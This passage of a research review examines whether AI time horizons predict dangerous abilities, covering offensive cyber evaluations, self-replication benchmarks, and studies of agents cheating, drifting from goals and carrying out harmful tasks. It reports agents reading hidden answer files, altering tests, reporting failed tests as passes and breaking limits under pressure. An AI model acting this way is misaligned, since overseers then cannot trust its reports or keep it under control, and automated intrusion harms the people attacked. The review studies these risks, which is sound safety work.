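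A short horizon is still informative if longer tasks in that area are harder for AI, but in some areas they aren't. When METR applied its method to questions about videos, human time had little connection with AI success, perhaps because a person has to watch a long video to answer even an easy question about it. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which used thousands of evaluations by workers and found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of jobs.

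A more troubling case is SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI built from paid freelance programming jobs. Better-paid jobs should take longer on average, so AI models should fail them more often, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa admits not knowing why. Price measures a job's length less directly than a timed attempt does, since it also depends on the job's urgency and the client's budget. Still, the link between length and difficulty is so strong in METR's own tasks that price should have shown some correlation with success.

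Agents also do worse on messy tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. In the 2025 paper, however, they improved at a similar rate on both, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it.

Work that depends on judgement may be harder to measure in hours. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks of this kind that are relevant to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America, which relied on a report in MIT Technology Review, one task asked models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

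These are only two tasks, and METR's researchers may set a high standard for tests in their own field. But the results fit a plausible explanation. AI companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a program can check the answer. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because its value might not be clear for months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and maths, where answers are easy to check. A fourth measure, a set of machine learning problems called WeirdML that models attempt without outside tools, didn't show the same acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be confident.

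If this explanation is right, extending the software trend will give too early a date for when AI can run a research programme. The explanation applies less to intrusion into computer systems, because a program can easily check whether a break-in worked.

### The dispute over METR's graph

METR agrees with its critics about many of the graph's weaknesses. Kwa says the number of long tasks was adequate for the original paper but became a problem as models improved. METR could fix this with enough money and time.

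Another objection is that the people METR times are too slow. METR hires skilled professionals, but Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish sooner. Other choices also change the times. For example, taking the ordinary average of each task's successful attempts instead of the geometric mean would make the times about 25% longer. Kwa replies that consistency matters more than the exact standard, because an error that affects all tasks equally leaves the trend unchanged.

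Even an error that grows with task length would have a limited effect on the long-run trend, because the tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, or about 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two and got the shortest ones right, the long-run doubling time would change by about 8%. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a weaker defence of the trend over the past year or two, which rests on a much narrower range of lengths.

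The objection that METR's tasks are unlike real work is harder to answer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically scored pass/fail tests favour clear-cut problems over the messy ones people face at work. Kwa largely agrees and gives two further reasons to expect bias. METR tends to design tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage within a year or two, so it may pick tasks that suit the next generation of models. AI companies can also train their models on any kind of task that can be scored automatically. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use for training, and the companies have far more resources.

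Kwa also points out that it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. It might describe an AI that can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one that can do the whole project alone. No task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a person, so METR's results can't show which meaning is right.

METR's supporters often respond that several other benchmarks show similar exponential trends. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph* (2026), counters in the AI newsletter Transformer that many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies tune their models for all of them. If the benchmarks share the same errors, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

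*WeirdML time horizons* gives evidence for both sides of this argument. No human times were available for the WeirdML problems, so the author used language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need. The resulting time horizons doubled about every five months, in line with METR's results. The author could check the estimates for only three tasks, and all three were much too long. The author therefore trusts the trend but not the horizons themselves.

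Witkin is probably right that the benchmarks can't establish a trend for work in general. The criticism has less force against the narrower claim that AI agents are finishing longer and longer software tasks. If companies train their models heavily on software problems, the resulting improvement in software ability is still real. But that training makes software horizons a poor guide to abilities that companies don't train for.

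### Other measures of difficulty

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, avoids the problems with human time by not using it. The index uses item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks into a single ability score. Since nobody has to time the tasks, it can include far more kinds of work than METR can. However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that the score is harder to interpret. Most people can picture a task that takes a day, but few would know what to expect from a model that gained ten points on an index.

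A single score also hides the differences between kinds of work. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) instead rates each question on 18 scales, covering demands such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. A language model assigns the ratings using written descriptions of each level. Each AI model then gets a profile of abilities instead of one number, where its ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

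This could help explain results that puzzle METR. Two tasks might both take a person an hour, one because it needs difficult reasoning and the other because it needs many simple steps, and a profile would show the difference. Researchers can also use the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed at a new question. But Zhou and colleagues worked mostly with single questions, and it is less clear how to rate a project whose demands emerge only partway through.

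Wang and colleagues count workflow steps, following a scheme by the organisational researcher Robert Wood. Their count is easier to apply to such projects and can show how far an agent got before it failed. But the number of steps can be a poor guide to difficulty, as it was in the puzzle experiments. Wood's scheme also includes how steps depend on each other and how the surroundings change. These would probably be better guides, but Wang and colleagues couldn't measure them.

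## Comparisons across models: do longer horizons go with dangerous abilities?

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's time horizon predicts dangerous abilities better than its general capability does. Time horizons for hacking have grown about as fast as those for software. But METR's horizons correlate very closely with general capability, so it is hard to tell whether they add anything to what general capability already predicts about danger.

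### How to test whether horizons add anything

A direct test would need three scores for each of many AI models: general capability (G), time horizon (H) and a dangerous ability (D), such as the share of simulated cyberattacks the model completes. A researcher would fit an equation like this one to the older models, then use it to predict D for newer ones:

D = a + b × G + c × (release date) + d × ln H

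If the predictions are just as good without the last term, H adds nothing.

The comparison has to control for release date because any two scores that improve over time will correlate. Suppose release date explains 90% of the variation in each of two scores, and the rest is unrelated noise. The correlation between them will be √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.9, even if the two abilities have nothing to do with each other. Among models released in the same month, the correlation would be zero.

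Real test scores behave much like this. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding. METR's horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test, so METR's horizons correlate with scores on nearly all of them.

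Including G can mislead in two ways. Any measure of G is noisy, so H might improve the predictions only because two noisy measurements are better than one. To rule this out, the researcher could check whether H helps more than an extra maths score would. Conversely, a general index may already include long agentic tasks, so some of H's predictive power would be attributed to G. The tasks used to measure H and D also shouldn't overlap, so anyone predicting hacking ability would first have to remove the cybersecurity tasks from METR's suite.

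The test would also need many models. If H and D still have a correlation of 0.5 after the researcher removes the effects of G and release date, the researcher would need about 31 models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.3 would require about 87. Nguyen and Fithian had METR results for 26 models, but many were successive versions from the same few companies, so the effective sample size is smaller.

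Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran part of such a test in *Safetywashing*, before METR introduced time horizons. They calculated a general capability score for dozens of language models and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of these benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthfulness, largely rose with general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. Using a rising horizon as a warning sign of danger has the same problem, because it might show only that the model is better at most things.

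### Time horizons for hacking

Cybersecurity has the best data of any dangerous ability, because several groups have applied METR's method to it directly. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used five benchmarks with tasks that take experts from half a second to 25 hours. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research later did the same with 291 tasks and ten security professionals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own estimates in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

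| Study | Success rate | Example of a horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes for the best models | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | About 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The doubling times agree more closely than the horizons. At five or six months per doubling, going from six minutes to three hours would take over two years, but the best models in the first two studies were less than a year apart. Most of the gap in horizons must therefore come from differences in the tasks, the human completion times and the test conditions. Peters (2025) acknowledges in *Extending cyber task horizons* that the first study gave models only one attempt at each task and relied on AI-assisted estimates of human time.

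A model's measured horizon also depends heavily on how much computing the tester allows. Lyptus Research limited models to two million tokens per task, which gave GPT-5.3-Codex a horizon of 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, its horizon was 10.5 hours. Anyone comparing hacking horizons with METR's would have to make sure that a difference between models didn't come from the token budget.

AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any one model still gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend and close to the limit of the test. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time,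 and the sixth after AISI lifted the model's token limit.

AISI calculates that METR's software horizons doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. This is good evidence that the two abilities have risen together, but they could have done so either because long-horizon skill made models better hackers or because both simply reflected better models. AISI seems to lean towards the second explanation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 suggested hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Because those gains include autonomy, this doesn't rule out that long-horizon skill contributes to hacking skill.

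### Does human time predict which attacks are hard?

The time people need for a hacking task is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. In *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of challenges that involve attacking AI systems, people averaged 2,440 and 2,099 hours on two of the challenges, and no model solved either. But several models solved another challenge in 24 to 84 seconds, while people took 41.6 hours on average.

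Some of this disagreement probably comes from the timings. Since 2,440 hours is more than 100 days without a break, the timings must include time when people weren't working on the problem, which makes them much less reliable than METR's timed attempts.

Some testers sort tasks by the expertise they require instead. AISI has four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that leading models scored near zero on Irregular's hardest level until mid-2025, and about 60% by late autumn. The expertise a task requires is different from the time it takes, since an expert might exploit in an hour a flaw that a novice would never find. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which both novices and technically trained people had great difficulty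 with the harder challenges, even with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. By June 2026, people with no such expertise could solve all of them with an AI agent.

Whether a model needs a long horizon to be dangerous also depends on which part of an attack it has to perform. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then build an exploit that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits but finds the evidence on finding vulnerabilities unclear. The startup AISLE reports that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. If so, part of an attack may not require a long horizon. But recognising a flaw is probably easier than locating it in a large program, so a whole attack may still require one.

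### Whole attacks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent must carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to a small, weakly defended company network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The same model solved every 8-to-12-hour task in the narrower suite, so longer attacks seem to be harder, although the ranges had a much larger token limit.

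Small differences in reliability per step can greatly change the success rate over 32 steps. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If all the steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attack, six successes in ten would require about 98% reliability per step, and one in ten would require about 93%. The real steps differ in difficulty, and agents can retry some of them, so these percentages only illustrate the scale of the effect.

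A model's skill at separate challenges can also overstate its ability to carry out a whole attack. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex did well on clearly defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of whole attacks. Its performance fell when a task required long coordination or time-sensitive decisions. Yet it has a hacking horizon of three to ten hours, depending on its budget.

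In December 2026 AISI published results for a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, which AISI tested with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

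The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is much closer to a dangerous ability than anything in the puzzle experiments. It also shows that correlation with horizon length gives limited warning, because the horizon can double steadily while success at a particular attack goes from zero to 100% between two models. Even if horizon length and attack success are closely related, developers would need to know in advance the horizon at which the jump occurs, and nobody has established that for a network like this one.

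### Self-replication and AI research

There is less evidence on self-replication, and it doesn't fit a simple ordering by how long tasks take humans. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues at AISI, 2025) divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. The best of the five models tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a METR horizon of about an hour. With ten attempts per task, its success rate was above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families when only the hardest version of each was counted.

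A model can therefore have many of the component skills without a long horizon. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not reliably combine them to set up copies that would keep running. Models also struggled with cloud companies' identity checks, which a person with a passport can pass in a few minutes, so the difficulty of these checks for AI has little to do with how long they take people.

RE-Bench is the best-known test of AI research ability. Wijk and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and found that the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high. Extra time helped the experts more than the agents, which supports the idea that long research tasks were harder for AI at the time.

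RE-Bench can't show whether human time predicts which research problems are hard, because METR counts all seven problems as eight hours long. The scores also aren't independent evidence that longer horizons go with research ability, because the problems are part of the suite METR uses to measure horizons, and they added several hours to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. A fair test would measure horizons on ordinary software work and use them to predict results on separate research tasks, including open-ended ones that require judgement.

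### How closely horizons follow general capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models without using human times. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope:

predicted score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then used about 60% of the models with METR horizons to find a formula that converts capability into a horizon:

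horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

In a check on the remaining models, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The table compares the formula's results for four models with METR's measurements from its original suite.

| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
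| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

All four predictions are within a factor of about 1.5, although the horizons differ by a factor of 25. Even a single test with no long tasks can predict horizons well. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, gives an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath gives 0.97, but only about ten models have both scores, and high correlations are easy to get with so few.

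abstatisticalconsulting, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, found an even closer match, with an R² above 0.99, using a version of the index that Anthropic publishes for its own models. This gave a predicted horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. The second figure is beyond what METR's tasks could measure.

These results weaken the case for the horizon as a separate warning sign more than its close match with an ability score from METR's own tasks does, because general indices draw mostly on other tests. The strong correlation between G and H also makes any separate effect of H harder to detect. If G explains 85% of the variation in H, a researcher needs about seven times as many models to estimate the effect of H as precisely as if the two were unrelated. If G explains 99%, the researcher needs about 100 times as many.

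The part of the horizon that G doesn't explain could still be informative. In the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a longer horizon than its general capability predicts, while o3 and GPT-5 have shorter ones. This fits Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which finds that one general factor accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker factor separates Claude models, which were better at agentic tasks, from models that were better at vision and advanced maths.

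Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. A single underlying ability may make models better at everything, or the abilities may be separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. H would probably be redundant under the first explanation. Under the second, a company could train its models for long software projects without making them much better at hacking, or the reverse, so past correlations would be a poor guide if training priorities changed. The second factor is some evidence for this explanation, but Epoch AI considers that evidence weak.

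The indices and the horizons may also share the same errors. Lewis points out that researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the acceleration that both measures showed in 2024 may be an artefact of test design. If so, their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What the public scores allow

The scores on dangerous abilities are too sparse for a proper test. Here are six models' results on CyScenarioBench, mostly from figures that Epoch AI collected.

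| Model | Developer | Runs that completed the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |

Half the models score zero, so the test can't rank them, and the other three are all later Anthropic models. Any measure that ranks those three above the rest, such as a horizon, a maths score or a release date, would appear to predict hacking ability. None of these models is in the earlier table of horizons. Most models whose horizons METR could measure well couldn't carry out the attacks, and METR's tasks were too easy to measure the horizons of those that could.

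Filling the gaps with predicted horizons would not help. According to monkfrom.earth's *GPT-5.5 AISI cyber evaluation*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Mythos Preview also has the longer predicted horizon, but both predictions come from a general capability index, so they can't show that horizons add any information beyond such an index.

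A better comparison would control for general capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and uses a scale comparable to the general index. A researcher could subtract each model's general score from its cyber score and check whether the difference is larger for models whose METR horizons are longer than their general capability predicts. The scaling allows this comparison between models, though not comparisons of long-term progress between fields.

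Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5's was about three months ahead. If Mythos Preview's horizon on ordinary software tasks was also longer than its general capability would suggest, that would be some evidence that the horizon works as a warning sign, though from only one model. METR would first need enough week-long tasks to measure that horizon.

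## Behavioural experiments: what agents do as tasks get harder

Time horizons and hacking scores measure what a model can do, but the difficulty of a task could also change what the model tends to do. In experiments, agents' mistakes are less consistent on harder tasks, and agents often cheat more when honest work is going badly. These effects seem to depend on how hard the task is for the particular model, so a more capable model may cheat less on today's tasks but start cheating on harder ones.

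### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across attempts, as when the model always picks the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of the total error, so it is 0 when all the error is bias and 1 when all of it is variance.

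One study used the length of a model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, as a stand-in for a task's complexity. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every test, the models' results were less consistent on tasks where they reasoned or acted for longer.

Those tasks were also harder, so difficulty might explain the whole pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same task. Longer attempts were much less consistent than shorter ones, but about as accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made most of them slightly more consistent, so the length of an attempt may partly result from confusion.

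Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

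I don't think that conclusion follows for misaligned goals, for several reasons.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

Bias and variance also don't correspond neatly to having or lacking a bad goal. A model that always misremembers the same chemical fact has high bias but no bad goal. If a model deliberately cheats in only some attempts, its error can be mostly variance. Suppose cheating counts as an error of 1, honest work counts as 0, and the model cheats with probability q. Then bias² is q², variance is q(1 − q), and error-incoherence is 1 − q. A model that deliberately sabotages 5% of its attempts would score 0.95, so its errors would look almost purely erratic.

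Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives behind their tasks matched what the developers intended, but they worry that consistent errors would dominate where the objectives are wrong. Their results are therefore most informative about honest attempts at tasks with a known right answer.

### Harmful requests that are too hard

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) varied complexity directly. Its test, OASIS, has 375 harmful tasks, such as fraud and data theft, and 60 harmless ones for comparison. The harmful tasks have three levels of complexity, based on how many tool calls they need, and three levels of concealment, based on how well the request hides its purpose. All 53 tools are simulated.

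Ma and colleagues tested eight models in a realistic condition, where the agent had to choose its own tools, and an idealised one, where the researchers supplied the right tool for each step. The table gives the results without random sampling, along with the average share of harmful steps each agent carried out.

| Model | Refusals, realistic | Refusals, idealised | Harmful steps carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
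| GPT-5 | 78% | 91% | 14% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76% | 95% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 94% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57% | 63% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 78% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 40% | 79% |

Better concealment consistently reduced refusals. As complexity increased, refusal rates rose and fell between levels, and several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more often at the highest level than at the lowest. Ma and colleagues call this the complexity paradox. They think the agents were failing to plan complex tasks, which looked like refusal, rather than being more careful with them. If so, a more capable version of the same agent could do more harm without any change in its propensities.

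This explanation is plausible, but a refusal rate can't confirm it if the rate also counts agents that were unable to do the task. The two conditions also complicate it, because every model refused more often when it didn't have to choose tools, whereas the paradox alone would lead us to expect fewer refusals on easier work. Ma and colleagues infer that planning interferes with a model's safety judgement. Another possibility is that seeing the right tools makes the purpose of a request more obvious. When the researchers drew the models' attention to possible harm by asking about it beforehand, the models almost always identified it.

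The models also differed in when they refused. About three quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started work, compared with less than 10% for every model outside the GPT-5 family. Stopping partway is useful on long tasks because a harmful purpose may not be clear at the start.

### Cheating near the limit of ability

OASIS tests whether an agent obeys a user who asks for something harmful. Cheating is closer to loss of control because the agent breaks the rules without anyone asking it to. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) suggests that agents may exploit shortcuts on tasks they can barely do, but doesn't test this.

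Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested whether models cheat more as tasks get harder. Five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. The harder levels had fewer guesses in Wordle, more discs in the Tower of Hanoi and more shuffling in the tile puzzle. In each game, models could cheat by reading a hidden file that contained the answer or by exploiting a bug that let them break the rules. For most models and games, cheating increased steadily with difficulty.

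Some of this cheating could be accidental. The bug in the Tower of Hanoi let models place a larger disc on a smaller one, and a model that makes more moves has more chances to do this by mistake. Accidents are a less convincing explanation in Wordle, where the harder games gave models fewer guesses. In some runs, models also acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Raising the stakes had little effect, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater pressure to win.

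Results from other tests mostly fit the same pattern. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave 20 coding tasks to eight models. It measured difficulty by how much the scores varied between attempts, since scores vary most on tasks that a model solves only some of the time. More models tended to cheat on tasks whose scores varied more. The two tasks on which no model cheated were among those whose scores varied least.

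In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the cheating rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. More data probably made honest work easier. But on a task where the data had no real pattern, the rate was only 16.3%. If the lack of an honest solution were enough to make agents cheat, this rate should have been among the highest.

However, agents do cheat on some impossible tasks. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, so no honest solution could pass. They wanted to know whether repeated failure puts a model into an internal state that leads to cheating. To find such a state, they had the model write stories, none involving cheating, about everyday tasks going well or badly. They used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds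 of story as a signal that a task is going badly.

In runs where Qwen cheated, the signal rose over the ten turns before the model first altered the tests and fell soon afterwards. Changing the signal also changed the model's behaviour. On one task, weakening it reduced cheating from 97% of runs to 39%, and the model kept trying honest repairs for longer. On another, strengthening it raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Weakening the signal much further eliminated cheating, but the model then often reported failed tests as passes.

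This is good evidence that a sense of failure can cause cheating in one model. Monitoring that signal alone would produce many false alarms, because 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal didn't distinguish cheating from honest failure.

If cheating depends on how hard a task is for the model, a fixed test will make newer models look more honest than they are. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, found that cheating generally fell as models solved more problems, but it couldn't rule out that the better models still cheat on harder tasks.

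Clear limits can prevent violations even under pressure. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models in ten fields of work. The agents were under pressure to finish, and had both an opportunity to do something unsafe and a permitted way to complete the task. They broke the limits on their behaviour in 62% of runs when given a degraded version of those limits, and in no runs when given the original version with the same tasks, pressure and tools. Difficulty was therefore not the main cause of these violations.

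Researchers also need to distinguish unwillingness to follow a rule from inability to follow it. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and unreliable tools each made agents less likely to satisfy a user's constraints when planning trips. But fitting a trip to a list of constraints takes skill, so part of this decline may be a loss of ability. *ScopeBench* (2026) ran 30 tasks both with and without limits on what the agent could do, using the runs without limits to measure ability separately. Models' success rates ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and they broke the limits in an estimated 13.3% to 65.6% of runs. A model's success rate did not reliably indicate how often it broke the limits, so a capability score is a poor substitute for testing whether an agent respects them.

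### Goals that drift over long runs

An agent could also drift from its original goal over a long run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a stock-trading simulation. The agent was told to pursue one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while news articles and emails encouraged another, such as making a profit. The main drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

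All four models drifted, but how much they drifted depended heavily on the wording of the goal. When the instructions simply stated a goal of maximising profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions.

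A harder version required agents to pursue a temporary goal before returning to their original one. They drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. Agents were worse at selling the shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs.

Length alone doesn't seem to explain this. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled the record with nonsense replies from the agent, drift grew with the number of replies. These results suggest that agents drift partly because they imitate their own earlier behaviour, much as models in the running-total experiment made more errors after seeing past errors. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

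Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. Other models then took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the handover followed a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. An agent that seems reliable alone could therefore drift when it continues another agent's work.

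Agents can also drift towards values that developers want. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily abandoned constraints that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted abandoning those values. They tended to violate the constraints more over time. An agent that stops following an instruction to weaken security has drifted from its assigned goal, though many people would prefer the result.

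Less drift is not always safer. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent's inability to stick to a goal currently limits the risk from deception. An agent that resists drift could pursue a harmful goal for longer and might also be harder to correct.

### How strongly a system pursues a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps predict what it does.

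The method starts with a possible goal and constructs a range of imaginary agents that pursue it, from completely unskilled to perfect. Each one acts as randomly as its level of success allows, which avoids building in any other assumptions. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) The researcher then finds the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system's choices and compares its predictions with random guesses:

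score = average of [ln(probability from the best-fitting agent) − ln(probability from random guessing)]

For a series of decisions, the differences add up. In the simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of 1/2, and ln(1/2) is −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting agent does too. The average logarithm of the probabilities this agent gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the location of the cheese.

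Success at an easy goal gets a lower score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best policy's score fell. Many policies would reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. The highest possible score also grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one two-way choice to 6.9 for ten, so a higher score on a longer task may only reflect more evidence.

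The score depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any predictable system looks perfectly goal-directed if its goal can be to do exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't rule out this absurd explanation, among others. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals in terms of outcomes instead of the system's own actions, and mention penalising complex goals as an alternative. The method also requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may be computationally impractical for large systems.

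A clumsy system can score low on this measure even if it is trying hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

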